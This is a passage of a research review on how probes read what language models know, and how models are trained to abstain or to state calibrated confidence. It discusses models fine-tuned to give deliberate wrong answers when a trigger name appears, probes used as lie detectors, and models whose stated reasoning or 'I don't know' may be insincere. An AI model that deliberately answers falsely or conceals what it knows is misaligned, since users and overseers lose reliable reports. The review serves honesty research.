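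Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, as they do in the vault example. If the key repeats a popular misconception and the model gives the true answer, training replaces that answer with "I don't know". A model can learn to fit such labels by predicting what people believe, but not by tracking its own recall. Asaria and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their labels on the model's log-probability instead of an answer key.

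### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human mistakes by using no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the words themselves matter less. It then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", by minimising

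(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by returning 0.5 for every text, but the other term would then add 0.25 per question. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the real question. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. That suggests the model still represented the right answers, but this evidence comes from one model because the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the others.

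Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can pass this consistency check without tracking truth, even with the second term. If h is 1 for questions with some arbitrary property and 0 for the rest, a probe that returns p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has zero loss. They then tested whether linear probes learn such properties in practice, which the proof doesn't show, by adding to film reviews a randomly chosen opinion from Alice that the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

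A probe that finds Alice's opinion is a simple example of a human simulator. The test was somewhat extreme because the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Contrast-consistent search is also a poor fit for abstention. Its loss penalises the probe for giving both texts a probability of 0.5, even though that is the output one would want when the model has no idea of the answer.

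### Models trained to make errors

To test elicitation, researchers need models that know the right answer but give a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models separately on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high.

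Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts, which are truthful contexts, and tested them on Bob's, which are untruthful. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the two contexts. When they fitted it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75% of the gap. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe fitted to Bob's answers and 0.87 for one fitted to correct answers in Alice's contexts.

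The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's output, and a late-layer probe on an abstaining model might do the same.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's. Adding the unlabeled hard questions made the method worse, even though being able to use them is supposed to be its advantage.

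Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without any examples of them. They recorded the probes' scores in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on a new question differed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The method may partly be detecting Bob's name, because the AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.90 on the three tasks where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

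Quirky models are a favourable case for elicitation because they still have to compute the right answer for Alice. A model that has learned to abstain on a question in every context doesn't have to compute the answer, and further training might weaken its internal representation of it. One could test this by training one copy of a model to answer for Alice and abstain for Bob, training another to abstain for both, and comparing how well probes recover the answer from each copy.

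### Later attempts at elicitation

Newer methods still tend to find whatever is most prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In a test designed to make it fail, the correct answer to which of two poems was better was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because this rule is unrelated to how the model judges poems.

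Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods under conditions closer to real use. Some datasets had a feature more prominent than truth, such as a statement's political leaning. Some had training examples that were nearly all correct, and others combined maths solutions with political value judgements that have no determinate answer. No method, including probes fitted on easy labeled questions, did well reliably under any of these conditions. Combining methods helped only partly.

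The mixed dataset of maths solutions and value judgements is the closest to abstention, because a good method should score the solutions high or low and the value judgements in between. Bao and colleagues suggest that truth probes are promising for elicitation because they generalise with limited supervision. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are.

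*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changed the training instead of searching the activations. Harris, Corra and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for judging whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be misled. At test time, it described an evaluator who could not be misled at all, a description the model had never seen in training.

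After training with the descriptions, the model wrongly accepted answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without them and 47.6% after training with shuffled ones. Three of nine training runs showed no benefit. The task was also fairly easy to generalise, because rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward whenever the reward for accepting it was below 1. Abstention training could similarly include descriptions of how reliable the answer key is.

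### Training a model to state what a probe reads

If a probe can estimate how likely a model is to be right, researchers can train the model to state that estimate. Guo and colleagues rewarded accurate statements of confidence, but Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, took the confidence directly from a probe. They trained the probe on the model's activations just before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be correct.

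Next, Xi and colleagues sampled responses to trivia questions and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score. In one response, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow, and replacing the stated confidence with the probe's score lowered it to 66%. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 such responses. The table shows results on three other sets of factual questions.

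| Source of stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled on trivia questions | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on unchanged confidence | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on the share of sampled answers that were correct | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on probe scores | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The share of correct samples was a more accurate estimate of the model's success on the training questions than the probe's score, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking more easily because the probe reads information already in the activations. The share of correct samples also varies for reasons that the activations don't encode, so the model can only memorise that variation. The same argument might favour using a probe to choose abstention labels,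 as GeoDe does.

However, the probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Among answers to the same question, it ranked correct ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.65, and picking the highest-scoring answer did about as well as majority voting. A probe like this can help a model abstain more accurately, but it is much less useful for finding the correct answer.

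Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model detected confident misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67. Fine-tuning on the probe's scores makes the model report what the probe detects, but also reproduce the probe's mistakes.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also used probe scores as training targets, but for a separate predictor. The predictor takes the model's activations from before it answers and estimates the score that a probe would give after the answer. This estimate can help a program decide whether to look something up, but the method doesn't change the model's own statements.

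### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, corrected stated confidence without retraining. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one direction tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, and another tracked the confidence it stated. The cosine between them was below 0.04 in every layer. A low cosine alone is weak evidence, but a comparison of ten-dimensional subspaces also found little more overlap than expected by chance.

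Their method uses a probe to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. It then asks the model for its confidence in a separate prompt and steers the reply by an amount that produced the desired average confidence on other questions. On competition maths problems, this cut calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 in a Llama model, from 0.351 to 0.033 in a Mistral model and from 0.360 to 0.107 in the Qwen model.

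Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the right information but fail to report it. The probe results support the claim that they have it. The steering results add less, because the method would presumably push the stated confidence towards any target, even a random one. An outside program reads the probe and chooses the steering strength, so the results don't show that the model itself uses the accuracy signal, as one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief requires.

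### A failed experiment and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found with Google's Gemma 3 4B that a model needs examples of doubt to learn to report it. The original model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

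Cacioli preregistered a plan to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and under the plan the project should have stopped.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which restored the low confidence targets, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on matching each target to its question, not just on practice at stating percentages.

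The result needs replication because Cacioli changed the plan after seeing the failure and used only one model and one training run. The model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, and it was right on 22% and 77% of those questions, respectively. Its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers probably did not cause this drop, because accuracy fell slightly further, to 49.6%, in the failed version.

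The shuffled control doesn't show whether the model learned to read an internal signal of failed recall or to recognise the kinds of question that are hard for such small models. It could have learned either, because Cacioli's targets came from graded answers, not from activations, and the model always got most questions right or always got them wrong. A probe on the original model's middle layers reached 0.837, so the original model's activations contained more information about correctness than the trained model expressed.

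### A forecaster's stated and internal probabilities

Forecasting questions don't need a human answer key, because events determine which answers were right. A reporter that copied people's expectations would lose accuracy whenever people were wrong. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future events from news articles.

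On held-out questions, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, versus 0.093 for the model's stated probability. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, its forecasts came true 70% of the time. But the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 versus 0.758 for the stated probability. The probe's advantage in this model is better calibration, and rescaling the stated probabilities might remove much of it.

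The same approach improved calibration in two GLM models that had no special training in forecasting. Calibration error was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for stated probability in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 and 0.255 in GLM-4.5-Air. After the researchers removed responses that gave away the answer or probability mid-reasoning, the probe still ranked forecasts clearly better than stated probability did in GLM-4.5-Air, but the difference in GLM-4.7-Flash could have been due to chance.

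It is less clear what the probe detects. Eternis-Forecaster was right on 86 to 94% of questions when the supplied articles mentioned the answer, and on only about 30% when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the articles contain an obvious candidate answer, without detecting any deeper estimate of what will happen.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles one at a time, which moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107. They call the probe a lie detector, although leaving an influence out of the reasoning is not the same as stating something false. The probe's output may also have moved because the probe partly detects the probability the model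 is about to state.

### Whether abstention training helps elicitation

Unlike training a model to repeat human mistakes, abstention training doesn't teach false answers, so it may leave more of the model's knowledge intact for a probe to read. The direct evidence for this is thin. Li and Gu's probes remained stable, but after only ten updates, and they detected missing premises rather than facts the model declined to state.

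When a model abstains, its output no longer contains an answer. A user can check "physics" against an encyclopedia, and even a wrong answer may point to something related. Most methods for finding hidden answers also need candidate answers to compare. Contrast-consistent search supplies both candidates for a yes-or-no question, but an open question needs a list. *Inside-Out* built its lists by sampling from the model, which would mostly return "I don't know" after successful abstention training.

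Researchers can try to force a model to answer by inserting an empty chain of thought and the start of an answer. Sarfati and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter forecaster, and the forced answer matched the model's usual one on 67% of questions. The same method might recover answers from a model trained to abstain, although the training may have changed its forced answers.

Abstention training also doesn't guarantee that "I don't know" is a sincere report. Elicitation would be most valuable on questions that people can't answer, but a model that follows the difficulty rule would abstain on exactly those, and users would see this as appropriate modesty. Training a model to state a probe's score doesn't solve this, because researchers fit the probe on questions whose answers they can check.

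A useful test would include questions that most people find hard but the model can answer, such as airport codes, and questions that people find easy but the model gets wrong, such as those about recent events. If the model's abstentions follow its accuracy when forced to answer, it is probably tracking its own knowledge. If they follow human difficulty, "I don't know" is weak evidence of what the model knows. Researchers can run this test only where someone knows the answers, so applying the result to harder questions would still mean hoping that it carries over, as with training the vault's reporter on simple cases.
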